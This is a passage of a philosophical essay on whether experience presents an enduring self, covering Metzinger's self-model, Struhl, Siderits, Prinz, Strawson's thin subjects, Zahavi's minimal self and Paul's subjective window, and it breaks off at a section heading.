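Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who works closely with neuroscientists, starts from an experiment that Struhl quotes him describing. An experimenter hides one of your hands, places a rubber hand in front of you, and strokes both hands at the same time. Suddenly you feel the rubber hand as your own. Metzinger concludes that what you experience as your body is the content of a model that the brain makes of the whole organism. He calls this model the *phenomenal self-model*. The brain also makes a model of the world with the self-model at its centre, which gives experience a point of view.

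Metzinger compares the brain to a flight simulator because both build a model of their surroundings and keep updating it. Pilots know they are in a simulator, but we don't experience the brain's models as models. He calls these models *transparent* because we notice only what they represent. We therefore seem to be directly aware of a self that owns the body and makes its decisions. In Metzinger's view, there is no such self, only brain processes and the model they produce.

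The rubber hand illusion is a real phenomenal illusion about oneself. You can see that the hand is rubber and still feel that it is yours. This supports the view that the self is an illusion of the same kind, because it shows that experience can misrepresent even what belongs to you, and that knowing the truth needn't correct the mistake. But the mistake is about where your body is now and has nothing to do with how long you have existed.

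A self-model could represent its subject without presenting it as lasting, just as the dot on a phone's map marks your position without indicating whether you are the person it marked last week. Metzinger says that the self-model also includes our relationship to the past and the future, but it could represent that relationship in several ways. It might represent this organism as having been at a birthday party, or it might represent something as wholly present both at the party and now. Transparency would make either content seem real, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

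Metzinger also says that the brain turns the self-model off in dreamless sleep. When the model restarts in the morning, any sense of having existed yesterday must come from its contents at that point, much of which presumably come from memory. So to explain the appearance of a self that has lasted for years, Metzinger seems to need something like Velleman's account.

The woman of fifty is a human being who was at the party, and her hands are hers, so a model that presented her as one living body with a past would be largely accurate. It would be an illusion only if it added something false, such as an inner owner or controller. Struhl quotes Metzinger's remark that we experience ourselves as able to start new chains of causes, and this may be such an addition. But something that starts an action need not exist for longer than the action takes.

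### Struhl and the square that isn't there

Struhl thinks the I-sense arises from the combination of the body model, episodic memory, storytelling and our dealings with other people. Like Albahari, he takes it to be a real feeling with a false content. He says that when you look in a mirror, you see the reflection as the outside of an inner "me", and that although you behave differently with different people, you experience yourself as one individual in several roles. He insists that in both cases you apprehend yourself directly, without inference.

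The example of the roles is weak because one human being really plays them all. Not everyone will recognize their own experience in the description of the mirror. Struhl supports that description with the psychologist Bruce Hood's remark that we "believe" the image to be an outer shell, but this is a claim about what we believe, not about how the image appears to us.

Struhl's comparison with the Kanizsa square is better. Four black discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a square that isn't there. If you look closely at the space between two discs, you find no edge, but the square comes back when you look at the whole figure again, even if you understand the trick. Struhl thinks the sense of "I" works the same way. Someone trained in mindfulness meditation can watch thoughts and sensations arise and disappear and find nobody behind them, but afterwards the sense of "I" returns.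 Struhl suspects that it returns even in fully enlightened people, because nobody could plan, choose and deal with others for long without it. He cites Khemaka, although in that story the sense of "I am" eventually disappears.

Struhl can use the comparison to answer Hume, who looked for a self and found only perceptions. Someone who inspects the gaps in Kanizsa's figure finds only blank paper, but that doesn't show that the figure never looked like a square. Similarly, Hume's search might have removed the appearance of a self.

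However, we know much more about how the square looks than about how the self seems. You can look at the whole figure and trace the square's sides while you still see it. If close attention makes the "I" disappear, we have to rely on people's reports of how things seemed when they weren't paying close attention, and those reports may be misdescriptions. A mere habit of thinking "me" could also stop while someone concentrated on individual sensations and start again when they went back to work.

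Struhl also explains why evolution might have produced a false appearance. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms pass on their genes, whether or not it is accurate. He thinks that a sense of self helped our ancestors bind their experiences together, control their behaviour and convince others that they were consistent and responsible. This might explain how we could perceive something that doesn't exist. But an accurate sense of oneself would have had the same advantages. People who store food for the winter need to care about whoever will be hungry then, who will be the same human being that is storing the food now. They would gain nothing more if they also seemed to have an inner self that is wholly present in both seasons.

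## The case that we misdescribe experience, and the part played by the word "I"

Velleman, Prosser and Struhl can each explain why people might think of themselves as lasting selves. They have more trouble showing that experience presents such a self before anyone thinks about it. In his reply to Struhl, Siderits argues that experience doesn't present one. He thinks people have ordinary perceptions, memories and desires, and add the lasting self when they describe them.

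### A mango without an "I"

Suppose you see a mango in a market, remember how much you enjoyed your first one years ago, and want to buy it. If someone asks why, you'll say it reminds you of the first mango you ever ate, taking for granted that you are the one who ate it. Siderits asks what feeling could make this assumption seem inescapable.

He then describes the same episode without the word "I". A sight triggers a memory trace left by an earlier taste in the causal series of mental events associated with this brain and body. The memory then produces a desire.

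The new description still contains a pointing word, the "this" in "this brain and body", and we need such a word in order to act. A map is useless if you don't know which point on it is *here*, and knowing that somebody wants a mango won't make you reach for your purse. Siderits thinks the longer phrase does everything "I" did, and concludes that first-person reports don't express any distinctive felt quality. On his view, we get the sense of being the same over time from our habit of using one convenient word for many causally connected things.

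The restatement alone doesn't establish this. It also leaves out the sweetness, and nobody would infer that remembered mangoes have no taste. A description can guide action well while omitting most of what an experience is like. The example works better as a challenge to someone who believes in a felt self. You can add the sweetness back without using "I", and they have to say what else is missing. For the woman who remembers her tenth birthday, you could add the candles, the low angle, the excitement and perhaps a feeling of familiarity, but none of these is something that has lasted from the party until now.

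"This" can replace "I" only if you understand it as picking out the brain and body you are thinking with. Otherwise, a doctor could show you a scan and you could say "this brain has a scar" without realizing that the brain was yours. The philosopher John Perry argued that no other term can replace "I" without some loss of explanatory force, as Liu explains in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on consciousness and the self. So Siderits probably hasn't eliminated the first person, but he may not need to, because thinking from a position doesn't require an experience of something that lasts and occupies it. A traveller can think "I'm here" in Lisbon on Monday and in Madrid on Tuesday without supposing that "here" names something that made the journey.

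### Prinz's search for a phenomenal "I"

Jesse Prinz, in *Waiting for the self* (2011), defends a strong version of Hume's report. He argues that no felt quality corresponds to the subject of experience, which he calls the "phenomenal I". He allows that you can experience yourself as an *object*, as you might when you catch sight of your face or feel your heart race, but claims that you never experience yourself as the one having the experience.

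According to Zahavi and Kriegel in *For-Me-Ness*, Prinz considers three possibilities and argues by elimination for the third. The first is that the "I" is an element of experience in its own right, alongside colours and sounds. The second is that there is a feeling of being an "I", but it consists entirely of perceptions, sensations and emotions. The third is that there is no such feeling. Prinz also examines several attempts to find the subject using neuroscience, and thinks they all fail.

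If you search for yourself while you are afraid, you may notice a pounding heart, a tight stomach and an urge to run. But these seem to be things happening in a body, and none of them is the one who is afraid. Action may look more promising, because when you raise your hand you seem to be *doing* something. You might feel an intention, some effort, and your arm moving as you expected. Without these, it's hard to say what would be left of the feeling that you are the one acting. If that feeling is all of them together, it exists, in the way that a chord exists when someone plays its notes. So it's hard to rule out that the feeling of being an "I" consists of more ordinary feelings. But that feeling would last only as long as the movement, and it would include nothing about the years before.

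Siderits makes a similar point about awareness. When you look at the mango, the closest you come to feeling a subject is sensing that there is awareness of the mango as well as the mango itself. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that we notice this awareness only "by the way" and never observe it directly. Siderits wonders how anyone could claim to have found the subject that has this awareness when even the awareness is so hard to observe.

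Zahavi and Kriegel reply that Prinz has left out a possibility. They think the "me" in experience is the way you have every experience, as something given to *you*, rather than an extra item like the taste of lemon or the smell of mint. You can grasp it, they say, by noticing what stays constant while the tastes and smells change.

Even if Zahavi and Kriegel are right, the feature they have in mind doesn't amount to an experience of a lasting self. They say it doesn't require you to be conscious of your identity as the subject of different experiences. Every photograph in an album has a point of view, but this doesn't show that the same camera took them all. In *The Who and the How of Experience*, Krueger accepts that experiences have a first-personal "how" but denies that this requires a stable, enduring "who" that has them.

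Prinz's own view suggests how people might misdescribe their experience. He thinks the self permeates consciousness, because your history, interests and goals affect what you notice. A woman who has become a baker may remember the icing on her birthday cake better than she remembers the guests. Her history shapes the whole memory without appearing in it, and she could easily mistake its influence for the felt presence of a self.

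### The same dispute about time

Among philosophers who think that time doesn't pass, illusionists hold that experience presents it as passing. Miller, Holcombe and Latham (2018), in *Temporal phenomenology*, develop the alternative view that people only *believe* their experience presents time this way. Adrian Bardon holds a view of this kind, as does Hoerl in *Do we (seem to) perceive passage?*. Philosophers who take this view need to explain how people could be so wrong about their own experience, and some of their explanations may also apply to the self.

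One explanation, described in *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?*, is that people make an inference without noticing. They already believe that time passes and assume that this belief comes from experience, so they conclude that experience must present time as passing. As a parallel, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers gave 54 wine tasters a white wine dyed red. The tasters described its smell in words normally used for red wine. They may have seen the colour, believed the wine was red, and inferred that it smelled red. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the colour might really have changed how the wine smelled to them, in which case they correctly described an illusory experience.

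This explanation also applies easily to the self. The woman of fifty believes she has lasted since her tenth birthday. If someone asks how she knows, she'll probably say she remembers the birthday, and she may then assume that everything she believes about herself and the party comes from the memory.

For this to work, the belief must have some source other than an experience of a lasting self. Struhl suggests that people believe in one partly because they want their lives to have meaning. Siderits objects that death can't threaten the meaning of your life unless you already regard the events in it as yours. This desire might therefore explain why people keep the belief, but not how they first acquire it. A more likely source is the way other people treat us. They have called the woman by one name since she was a baby, shown her photographs of herself and held her to her promises. All this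 concerns a human being who really has lasted, but it could also encourage her to think that something inside her has stayed the same.

Miller, Holcombe and Latham also suggest that language causes both the belief that time passes and the false description of experience. Every language has words for locating events relative to the moment of speaking, because speakers need them. Many people also speak as though time were moving towards them ("Christmas is approaching") or as though they were moving through time ("we're getting close to Christmas"). People who describe their experience in these words may come to believe that it presents movement through time. The second kind of phrase is also relevant to the self, because it likens a person to a traveller, who is wholly present in a town when she arrives. English speakers also talk about the self as a separate thing, as when they say they are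 trying to find themselves.

*Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* compares this to describing a sunrise. We say we saw the sun rise, though we saw the effect of the earth's turning. Elizabeth Anscombe recalled that Wittgenstein, her teacher, once asked why people say it was natural to think the sun went round the earth. She supposed it was because it looked that way. He asked what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth turned.

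You can ask the same question about the self. If it seems to you that a single self has lasted since your childhood, how would things have been different if it had seemed that there was only a series of connected experiences? The question has an answer for the Müller-Lyer lines, because everyone knows how lines look when they look equal. It's much harder to answer about the self, which suggests that people may be choosing between two descriptions that fit their experience equally well. But this isn't conclusive, because if everyone's experience always presented a lasting self, nobody would have anything to contrast it with.

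Hoerl looks to perception for the source of the mistake. You can see the second hand of a clock move, but the hour hand moves too slowly, so you know it has moved only because you see it in one position and remember it in another. The two experiences differ because you see the second hand change position but have to piece together the same kind of change in the hour hand. Hoerl thinks that some philosophers misunderstand this difference and suppose that the second hand presents them with a special flowing quality in addition to its change of position.

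The woman may misunderstand memory in a similar way. She remembers her tenth birthday from the inside but knows about her first only from photographs. She might say the difference is that the memory has her *self* in it, when perhaps she only knows about the two parties in different ways. This explanation is attractive because it starts from a real feature of experience and doesn't require her to have a false belief already. But it doesn't fully explain her belief that she has lasted. She also believes she was the baby in the photographs, so the belief extends further back than the experiences that supposedly suggest it.

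One of Hoerl's arguments is less useful when applied to the self. It concerns colour phi, an effect in which a red spot flashes on a screen, followed by a green spot a little way off, and people see a single moving spot that abruptly changes colour on the way. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks the brain creates an illusion of flow here, and does the same when we watch things that really move. Hoerl answers that we can describe the illusion in colour phi without mentioning flow. There appears to be one moving spot, but there are only two stationary flashes. A rolling billiard ball really is one moving thing, so watching it doesn't involve this illusion, and colour phi gives us no reason to think it involves a different one.

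People who call the self a phenomenal illusion can say that their case is more like the flashes than the billiard ball. They believe that what seems to be one self is a series of distinct mental states, and colour phi shows that perception can present two things as one. This gives their view some support, though the effect takes only a fraction of a second and doesn't show whether the single spot seems to endure or to perdure. But if what we experience as lasting is simply a human being, the case is like the ball after all, and nothing need be illusory.

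Hoerl also mentions that the second hand of his wristwatch moves in about five small jerks every second. He has no inclination to think that the hand persists differently from a smoothly rolling ball. People also don't conclude from sleeping at night that they persist in an interrupted way. The way we think something persists seems to depend little on how smooth our experience of it is.

### What "I" and "self" refer to

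Hume suspected that some questions about identity were grammatical, and several later philosophers have explained how words such as "I" and "self" could mislead us.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist, suggested that we should say "it thinks" instead of "I think", just as Germans say *es blitzt*, "it is lightning". The "it" in that sentence doesn't refer to a thing that does the lightning. If thinking is similar, someone who takes "I think" to describe a thing and its activity has inferred that thing from the grammar. According to Liu, Friedrich Nietzsche similarly suspected that our habit of dividing sentences into subject and predicate led us to believe in a self.

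Roderick Chisholm's reply to Hume may be an example of this mistake. Hume says that he always stumbles on some perception, and Chisholm, in Liu's account, points out that there is already an "I" who does the stumbling. English requires a subject there, just as it does in "it is raining". Chisholm could answer that stumbling, unlike raining, needs somebody to do it, but David Hume, the human being, meets that requirement.

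Lichtenberg's proposal goes too far in one respect. If one guest thinks the cake is good and another thinks it is bad, "it thinks the cake is good and it thinks the cake is bad" sounds like a report of one confused mind. We need some way to say which thoughts go together, but a human being's name is enough for that, so this need is not evidence of a separate self.

Wittgenstein distinguished the use of "I" as *object* from its use as *subject*. If you say "I have a bump on my forehead" because of what you see in a mirror, you are using "I" as object, and you could be looking at someone else's forehead. If you say "I have a toothache", you are using "I" as subject, and it makes no sense to suppose that you have noticed a toothache and mistaken somebody else for yourself. Wittgenstein thought that because we don't pick out a body when we use "I" as subject, we get the illusion that we are picking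 out something bodiless.

This is a persuasive account of how a false description could arise. You can't mistake someone else for yourself, so you assume that you must perceive yourself unmistakably. Sydney Shoemaker's explanation, which Liu also sets out, is that you don't identify anyone. If you knew yourself only by some identifying feature, you would first have to know that the feature was yours. Because you skip identification, you can avoid this error without perceiving a self. This protection against error also gives little support to the idea of a *lasting* self. Parfit's Jane seems to remember seeing lightning in Venice, and if she said "I saw that", she would be wrong about who saw it.

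In a 1975 paper, *The First Person*, Anscombe argued that "I" doesn't refer to anything. If it did, she thought, it could never fail to pick out the right thing. She imagined being unable to see, speak or feel any part of her body, perhaps while floating in a tepid bath, and still thinking, "I won't let this happen again!" If "I" referred to something guaranteed to be present to her even then, it couldn't be her body, so it would have to be a purely mental ego like the one Descartes believed in. But she saw no way to be sure that the same ego was present in each "I"-thought, or even that there weren't ten of them thinking in unison. So she gave up the assumption that "I" refers, and blamed it for what she called the "grammatical illusion of a subject". If she was right, people who look inward for the thing they call "I" won't find it, because the word doesn't refer to anything.

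Perry's account of "I" is a simpler solution. Liu explains that on this account, using the word in a particular context is enough to make it refer to the speaker. If Anscombe said "I" in the bath, she would refer to the human being in the bath, whether or not she could feel her body. The word can't fail to refer because of a rule about how we use it, and the rule doesn't require the speaker to have any special awareness of what it refers to. When the woman of fifty says "I was at that party", she refers to a human being who was at the party, and what she says is true.

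This reply seems correct, and it counts against the view that the word "I" misleads people by itself. We use one name for a dog throughout its life without supposing that the name refers to something inside the dog, and the word "chariot" didn't mislead King Milinda. If "I" is more misleading than these words, it must be because of some special feature, such as our ability to use it without identifying anyone.

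A shift in what people mean by "I" may also contribute. Galen Strawson, whom Liu quotes, says that when he talks about himself he sometimes means only the inner subject and sometimes the whole human being. Someone who doesn't notice the switch could start from the true thought "I was at the party", where "I" means the human being. She could then conclude that the inner subject was there too, and report that her memory presents it as having been there.

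The meaning of "self" is even less settled than that of "I". Eric Olson argued in 1998 that philosophers who debate the self don't agree on a definition or even on clear examples. Some mean a subject of experience, others an unchanging core, a personality or a whole person. He concluded that there is no single problem of the self and that we would do better to drop the word. So if someone says "I feel that I have a lasting self", we can't tell whether the statement is false until we know what she means by "self". She may be making a mistaken claim about an enduring inner thing, or saying clumsily that she still has her old sense of humour.

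### Evidence from children and from other languages

If words make people misdescribe themselves, there should be signs of this as children learn the words. Siderits relies on Radu Bogdan's work. Newborns look intently at simple pictures of smiling faces, and infants follow other people's gaze, but Bogdan argues that children begin to develop an adult understanding of minds only at about four. They apply it to other people before themselves. Siderits infers that a sense of self also appears late, and that children probably acquire it from their culture.

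The evidence is about how children understand mental states, and only indirectly about the word "I". Two-year-olds commonly say things like "I want it", so if the word alone produced a sense of self, they should have one well before the age of four. A child who can't yet attribute experiences to herself can't report feeling like a lasting self, even if she does feel like one. When she later starts to report this feeling, she may have acquired a new belief, or she may only have learned to describe a feeling she already had.

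Siderits uses the late appearance of the sense of self in a broader argument against a phenomenal illusion. He finds it easy to believe that evolution gave us the mechanism behind the Kanizsa square, since the visual system has to find edges, it exaggerates contrast where a border is incomplete, and much of the machinery is in the retina. An inherited mechanism for the self would have to do far more. It would have to make our experiences seem unified, both at a time and over time, and make it seem that they have a subject and that our actions have an agent. Siderits doubts that any single inherited feature of the brain could do all this, especially since parts of the brain can take over the work of damaged ones. He thinks it more likely that some early cultures encouraged a sense of "I" and did better than those that didn't, which he takes to make a phenomenal illusion less likely.

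That last step is weak, since learning can change how things look. Once you have learned to read, you can hardly see a familiar word as just a pattern of marks. Culture could similarly teach people to *experience* themselves as lasting.

Comparisons between languages don't yet help much. The studies that *Does it really seem to us as though time passes?* cites are about time rather than the self. In a well-known 2001 study, Lera Boroditsky compared how English and Mandarin speakers think about time, but in 2007 J. Y. Chen reported a failed attempt to replicate her result. Boroditsky and two colleagues returned to the question in a later paper. Even if such effects are real, they show that language influences how people *think* about time, which doesn't establish that it makes them misreport their experience.

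A direct test of whether language produces the belief in a lasting self would compare English speakers, who use "I" constantly, with speakers of languages such as Spanish or Japanese, who often omit the pronoun. Researchers could ask both groups about particular memories and check whether the English speakers more often claim to find a lasting self in them. Siderits cites no such study, and the evidence for his view that language produces the belief is thin. There are also reasons not to expect a large difference. A Spanish verb marks the first person even without the pronoun, and so does the Latin *cogito*, "I think", from which Descartes concluded that he was a thinking thing. Buddhists who wrote in Pali and Sanskrit could also omit the pronoun, and they thought that every unenlightened person had a sense of "I".

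### How a report of one's own experience could be wrong

Someone might object that people can't be wrong about their own experience. If you seem to be in pain, you are in pain. So if you seem to feel a lasting self, surely you do feel one, even if no such self exists.

The word "seems" can express a belief or describe a feeling. If it seems to you that you left the oven on, you are inclined to believe it, but you may have no feeling that presents the oven as on. "It seems to me that I feel a lasting self" may likewise express a belief about your experience, and such beliefs can be false.

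Pain is also an unusually favourable example. You can hardly be wrong that your ankle hurts, but you can be wrong that it hurts like a torn ligament, because you may know little about how a torn ligament feels. A report of a lasting self is more like the second description. It concerns a whole life, and if "lasting" means *enduring*, it also relies on a distinction between two ways of existing over time that few people have considered.

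The woman's report is false if her memory presents only the candles and the excitement. She can't settle this just by remembering the party again, because she would bring the same beliefs and words. Other people could test what her report depends on. If it changed when they rephrased the question, while the memory stayed just as vivid, that would suggest that the report reflected the wording. If she still made the same report after giving up the belief and learning to describe her memories without "I", it would be more likely that the memory presents a self. Neither result would be decisive, since a change of belief might also change the experience, as the colour of the wine may have changed its smell.

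People who think that we misdescribe our experience can't rely on introspection either. Hume and Prinz say that they look for a self and don't find one, but those reports can be wrong, just as reports of finding a self can. Siderits admits in a footnote that he is sceptical about felt qualities in general, though he intends his argument to persuade people who believe in them. Hoerl grants that a philosopher who reports an experience of passage is entitled to reject a correction unless it comes with an explanation of how the mistake arose. There are several plausible explanations of how people could mistakenly report a lasting self, but nobody has yet shown that any of them is what happens.

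It's also possible that most people make no mistake. *Against Passage Illusionism* raises the possibility that people describe their experience of time accurately, and that only philosophers who read too much into these descriptions are mistaken. The woman might say that she feels like the same person who blew out the candles, and mean only that she remembers doing it.

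## The case that experience acquaints us with a real subject

People who say they feel like selves may be describing their experience correctly, and what they describe may exist. Nida-Rümelin defends a strong form of this view, in which a simple subject lasts a whole life. Galen Strawson, Dan Zahavi and L. A. Paul defend weaker forms that do not rely on a soul or any other lasting substance. Strawson's subjects last a few seconds each. Zahavi's self is a feature that a person's experiences share, so it can span decades without being a separate thing. Of these three, only Paul says that the subject *endures*, and she means that it endures in experience, over a short stretch around the present.

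### A new subject after every break

In *Radical self-awareness*, Strawson starts by arguing that a pain is a feeling, and that there can't be a feeling unless someone or something feels it. He intends this as a minimal claim. If you know only that a pain exists, you can conclude that it has a subject, but not that the subject is a soul or a brain, or that it lasts.

Strawson then imagines that the brain activity that makes up your present experience exists by itself. Your experience would still exist, so something would still be having it. He calls this minimal subject the *thin* subject. It exists only while there is experience, so there is none in dreamless sleep, and a new one begins after every break in experience.

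The number of subjects in a life depends on how often experience breaks off. In a 1996 essay for the London Review of Books, Strawson reports that his consciousness keeps lapsing and restarting, and suggests that unbroken stretches almost never last more than a few seconds. If they average three seconds, a sixteen-hour waking day contains roughly 19,000 subjects. *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019) quotes his name for this, the "Pearl view", on which selves follow one another like pearls on a string. People who notice no such gaps may doubt that the subjects are so brief, but they could still accept the argument that every pain has a subject.

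In *Self-awareness*, Strawson argues that this subject is also acquainted with itself:

1. When a subject has an experience, having it is a property of that subject.
2. To have an experience is to experience having it.
3. To experience a property that something has is to experience that thing.
4. So in every experience, the subject experiences itself.

The argument doesn't require introspection, so it applies even to sea snails if they have any experience at all. Strawson grants that a snail's experience might contain nothing but red, and he denies that this basic self-awareness includes any sense that the experience is one's own.

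The third step establishes less than it may seem to. Suppose you see a yellow speck on a distant hill, and the speck is your sister's car. You are seeing her car, but it doesn't look like a car. Similarly, a subject could experience itself by experiencing red, even if nothing in the experience presented a subject. Strawson insists that the subject experiences itself *as* a subject, but he explains that this requires only experiencing one of its mental properties, not having a concept of a subject. Prinz, who found no felt quality that corresponds to the "I", could accept nearly all of this. So we may be acquainted with a subject in Strawson's sense even if no subject is part of the phenomenal content of our experience.

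Strawson also needs to show that the subject ends when the experience does. Sydney Shoemaker, reviewing Strawson's book *Selves*, finds no good argument for this. Nobody can be a husband without being married, but the man who is a husband existed before his wedding. Likewise, Louis, the person in Strawson's example, has no experiences while he is sound asleep, but whoever has them when he wakes may already be lying in the bed. Strawson had anticipated a ruder version of the objection, about a "thin eater" who exists only while eating. He conceded that his definition alone can't show that thin subjects are important, and relied on a further argument that an experience is a better example of a single, unified thing than a brain or a body is.

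Shoemaker has the stronger argument. Strawson's own rule was to include in the idea of a subject only what the existence of experience guarantees, and the existence of experience doesn't guarantee that the subject stops when the experience stops. The brain activity he imagines shows at most that a subject *could* consist of so little. A one-room hut is a house, but it doesn't follow that every room in a large house is a house. When the fifty-year-old woman feels excited at the memory of her tenth birthday, the subject of her excitement may be either the woman herself or something that lasts three seconds.

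It may also seem odd to call something so brief a self. *The Phenomenological Self* (Lenzo, 2014) explains how Strawson arrives at this view. Strawson lists what people ordinarily take a self to be, including that it persists, acts and has a personality, then removes whatever isn't essential to feeling like a self. He removes persistence because some people, himself included, say they have a vivid sense of self without feeling that they persist. This leaves a subject of experience that is a single mental thing, and Strawson holds that selves exist if anything fits that description.

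If someone does feel that she has lasted, this method supports only part of that feeling. Another difficulty, as Shoemaker points out, is that Strawson also removes the requirement that a self be distinct from the whole human being. A person might then fit the description, and people last for decades.

Strawson sees no conflict between his view of subjects and Hume's, and complains about readers who think Hume denied that we experience ourselves. Hume did say that a mind whose only perception was thirst would give us no notion of a self. But Strawson thinks that a subject is nothing over and above its experience, so he can count the thirst itself as a subject. He agrees with Hume that we have no evidence of a substance that lasts through the succession of experiences. They differ mainly over whether to call anything in that succession a self. In the 1996 essay, Strawson suggests that certain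 Buddhists may have the best account, on which a self exists at any moment but has no long-term continuity.

### What stays the same between an apple and a lemon

Zahavi (2011), in *The Experiential Self*, thinks that something carries over from one experience to the next. He asks you to imagine seeing a green apple, then seeing a yellow lemon, and then remembering the lemon. The first and last experiences differ in both their object and their kind, yet Zahavi says they don't differ as radically as your experience differs from someone else's. You have both of them *first-personally*, in a way that nobody else can.

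Zahavi calls this first-personal givenness the *minimal self*. In *Subjectivity and Selfhood*, he recommends talking about the "subjectivity of experience" rather than the "subject of experience", because "subject" suggests something that could exist apart from its experiences, whereas no experience can occur without its subjectivity. He agrees with Hume that experiences have no separate owner, but thinks Hume was wrong to look for the self among the things he was aware of rather than in how he was aware of them.

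Some psychiatric patients say that certain thoughts in their minds are not their own, which casts doubt on whether every experience has this givenness. Critics also object that, even if every experience has it, givenness is too thin to count as a self. Albahari, for example, reserves the word "self" for something bounded and separate. Georges Dreyfus, who also defends a Buddhist denial of the self, accepts a stream of self-aware experiences but denies that anything in it endures from childhood to adulthood.

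Zahavi admits that his minimal self doesn't cover everything people mean by "self". He thinks a full account must include the self that makes promises, feels shame and is shaped by its values. But he denies that his critics' definition is the ordinary one. He doubts that people usually think of themselves as something that stays unchanged from birth to death, whatever language they learn and whatever happens to them. He meant to defend only a thin self, against people who say that experiences are fundamentally impersonal. This reply seems fair, but it leaves him and Dreyfus little to disagree about except whether the minimal self lasts.

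Zahavi argues that first-personal givenness can make someone a *particular* self even though everyone's experiences have it. He imagines two clones who are exactly alike in body and mind. An outsider would find the same givenness in both, but if you are one of the clones, you have only your own experiences first-personally, and you won't confuse the other clone's headache with yours.

The answer works for experiences you are having now but is harder to extend to past ones. You aren't having yesterday's experiences now, any more than you are having your clone's. You can only remember them. Zahavi says that if you have first-personal access to a past experience, it automatically appears as your own, and that memory can't be wrong about this, though it can be wrong in other ways. He says sleep and comas don't threaten the self, because its sameness depends on how you have your experiences, not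 on an unbroken stream of them.

Parfit's Jane, who remembers lightning that someone else saw, is a problem for this claim. If surgeons could transfer memories, either her memory would be wrong about whose experience it was, or she would share a minimal self with the man who saw the lightning. In the second case, one self would belong to two people who might be in different cities.

Forgetting causes the opposite problem. Zahavi describes a man who makes a decision early in life that shapes his whole career, and later forgets making it. Zahavi concedes that we couldn't call the decision his on the basis of the minimal self alone. He explains why the decision is still the man's by appealing to the man's life story and relations with other people. So if we go by access to past experiences, the minimal self doesn't last in the way people think they do.

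Zahavi eventually asks whether the self that remembers an event from fifteen years ago is numerically the same as the self that lived through it, or only a similar self with the right causal connection to it. He says he hesitates over such questions, but he gives two reasons for rejecting a series of similar selves. He finds it very counterintuitive that a stream of consciousness could start as his and end up as someone else's. He also thinks that if the selves in one stream were distinct, they would be related to each other as he is to another person, which he finds absurd.

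But distinct selves needn't all differ to the same degree. Parfit's successive subjects would be more closely related than strangers are, because each would inherit memories, intentions and character from the one before. Zahavi reports Dreyfus as saying that the person who remembers differs from the person remembered, but much less than two people differ from each other. If that position is coherent, Zahavi's two options aren't the only ones.

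Zahavi later described persistence as an important difference between his view and Strawson's. He thinks each of Strawson's subjects belongs to a single experience, whereas many experiences can share the minimal self. But experiences can share first-personal givenness without sharing a lasting subject, since every runner in Parfit's relay of subjects could have experiences first-personally. If givenness is a general feature of experience, it can stay the same while one subject replaces another. If it is givenness *to one particular subject*, we would already need to know that the subject is the same to know that the givenness is.

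Zahavi's last reply is that anyone who wants more than the continuity of the stream and its shared givenness is "looking for the wrong kind of identity". He also compares the unity of consciousness over time to pain, which is real if you experience it. The comparison is plausible for a melody heard as continuous, because the unity is part of hearing it. But it doesn't settle what connects a birthday party to a memory of it forty years later, since no single experience includes both. Lenzo similarly concludes that Zahavi builds more unity into the minimal self than he may be able to justify. Lenzo thinks Strawson errs in the other direction, by misdescribing the stream of consciousness and leaving out the feeling of being an agent.

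### The window around the present

In *The Subjectively Enduring Self*, Paul (2016) starts with two ways of knowing where you are in a video game. The main screen shows the scene through your character's eyes, and a small map in the corner shows your character from above. Paul thinks we can picture ourselves at other times in both ways. You can imagine a future situation as you would face it, which she calls the *agential* perspective, or observe yourself in it as you might observe someone else.

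Distance in time affects which perspective comes naturally. If you think about where you'll be in thirty seconds, you'll probably imagine looking out from there, and you'll probably remember where you were thirty seconds ago the same way. For more distant times people more often switch to the observer's view, and Paul cites a 2006 study by Emily Pronin and Lee Ross in which even a day's distance could have some effect. Paul calls the stretch over which the agential perspective comes without effort a *window*. It moves forward as time passes, and its edges aren't absolute, because a taste or a smell can put you back behind your own eyes in childhood. The woman of fifty who pictures the candles from table height is taking the agential perspective on a time far outside her window.

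Paul argues that within the window, you represent your near past, present and near future from what seems to be one continuing point of view, so the subject endures *in experience*. She thinks this is compatible with a person who perdures. The map in the game could show a series of separate dots while the player still had the impression of a single character's view.

Paul's view allows a person to become a different subjective self without any sudden break. Suppose that at fifty the woman can still see things as she did at forty, and that at forty she could still see things as she had at thirty. But at fifty she finds her outlook at thirty so foreign that she can think about it only as an observer. On Paul's account, she is the same subjective self at fifty as at forty, and at forty as at thirty, but not at fifty as at thirty. The relation isn't *transitive*, because it can hold between each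 pair of neighbours in a series and fail between the first and last.

So this relation can't be numerical identity, for the same reason that Parfit's strong connectedness can't. It may also hold in only one direction. Paul describes a blind saxophonist who is considering an operation that would let him see. He can't imagine what seeing will be like or how it will change him, so he can't project himself through the change as an enduring self. After the operation, he might well remember what his life was like before. If being the same subjective self depends on what someone can imagine or remember, the sighted man could count the blind man as himself, although the blind man couldn't do the same in advance.

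Paul accepts that transitivity fails, and can reply that her claim was only about how the self is from within. Appearances of sameness often aren't transitive. In a long row of paint samples, each may look the same colour as the next even though the first and last plainly differ. She also admits that it isn't clear which features of a perspective must stay the same, or how much they can change.

Given this reply, it matters what experience presents within the window. Paul at first uses "enduring" in its usual sense. If experience presents a self that endures in that sense, but the person really perdures, Velleman would call the result an illusion. Paul avoids the word "illusion" because she thinks subjective reality is as real as any other, and that experience determines its structure. But this makes it hard to distinguish "the self endures subjectively" from "the self seems to endure".

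Elsewhere Paul describes the experience as one of *qualitative continuity*, in which your perspective stays similar in the ways that matter. That experience could easily be accurate, since your outlook rarely changes much in thirty seconds. But Parfit's replica on Mars begins with an outlook exactly like yours and is still someone else, so a similar outlook doesn't show that the same self has endured. Paul's evidence, which concerns how we imagine and remember other times, also supports continuity of outlook better than it supports a single self that is wholly present throughout.

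On this weaker reading, Paul does not disagree with Hume about lasting substances. She assumes, for simplicity, that a conscious individual is a series of connected stages. Her window also contains the kind of smooth succession that Hume thought we mistake for one unchanging thing. Paul can agree that this is a mistake, and add that it is not wrong to say only that one is looking at the world from the same point of view as a minute ago.

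## Whether felt continuity is a feeling of being the same self

The girl at the birthday party hears each note of the singing lead into the next. This flow is a natural place to look for an experience of a lasting self, because it seems to be present whenever we are awake and doesn't depend on remembering distant events. It covers a shorter time than Paul's window, and it differs from Hume's smooth transition, which occurs when someone thinks back over past perceptions.

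### How a melody holds together

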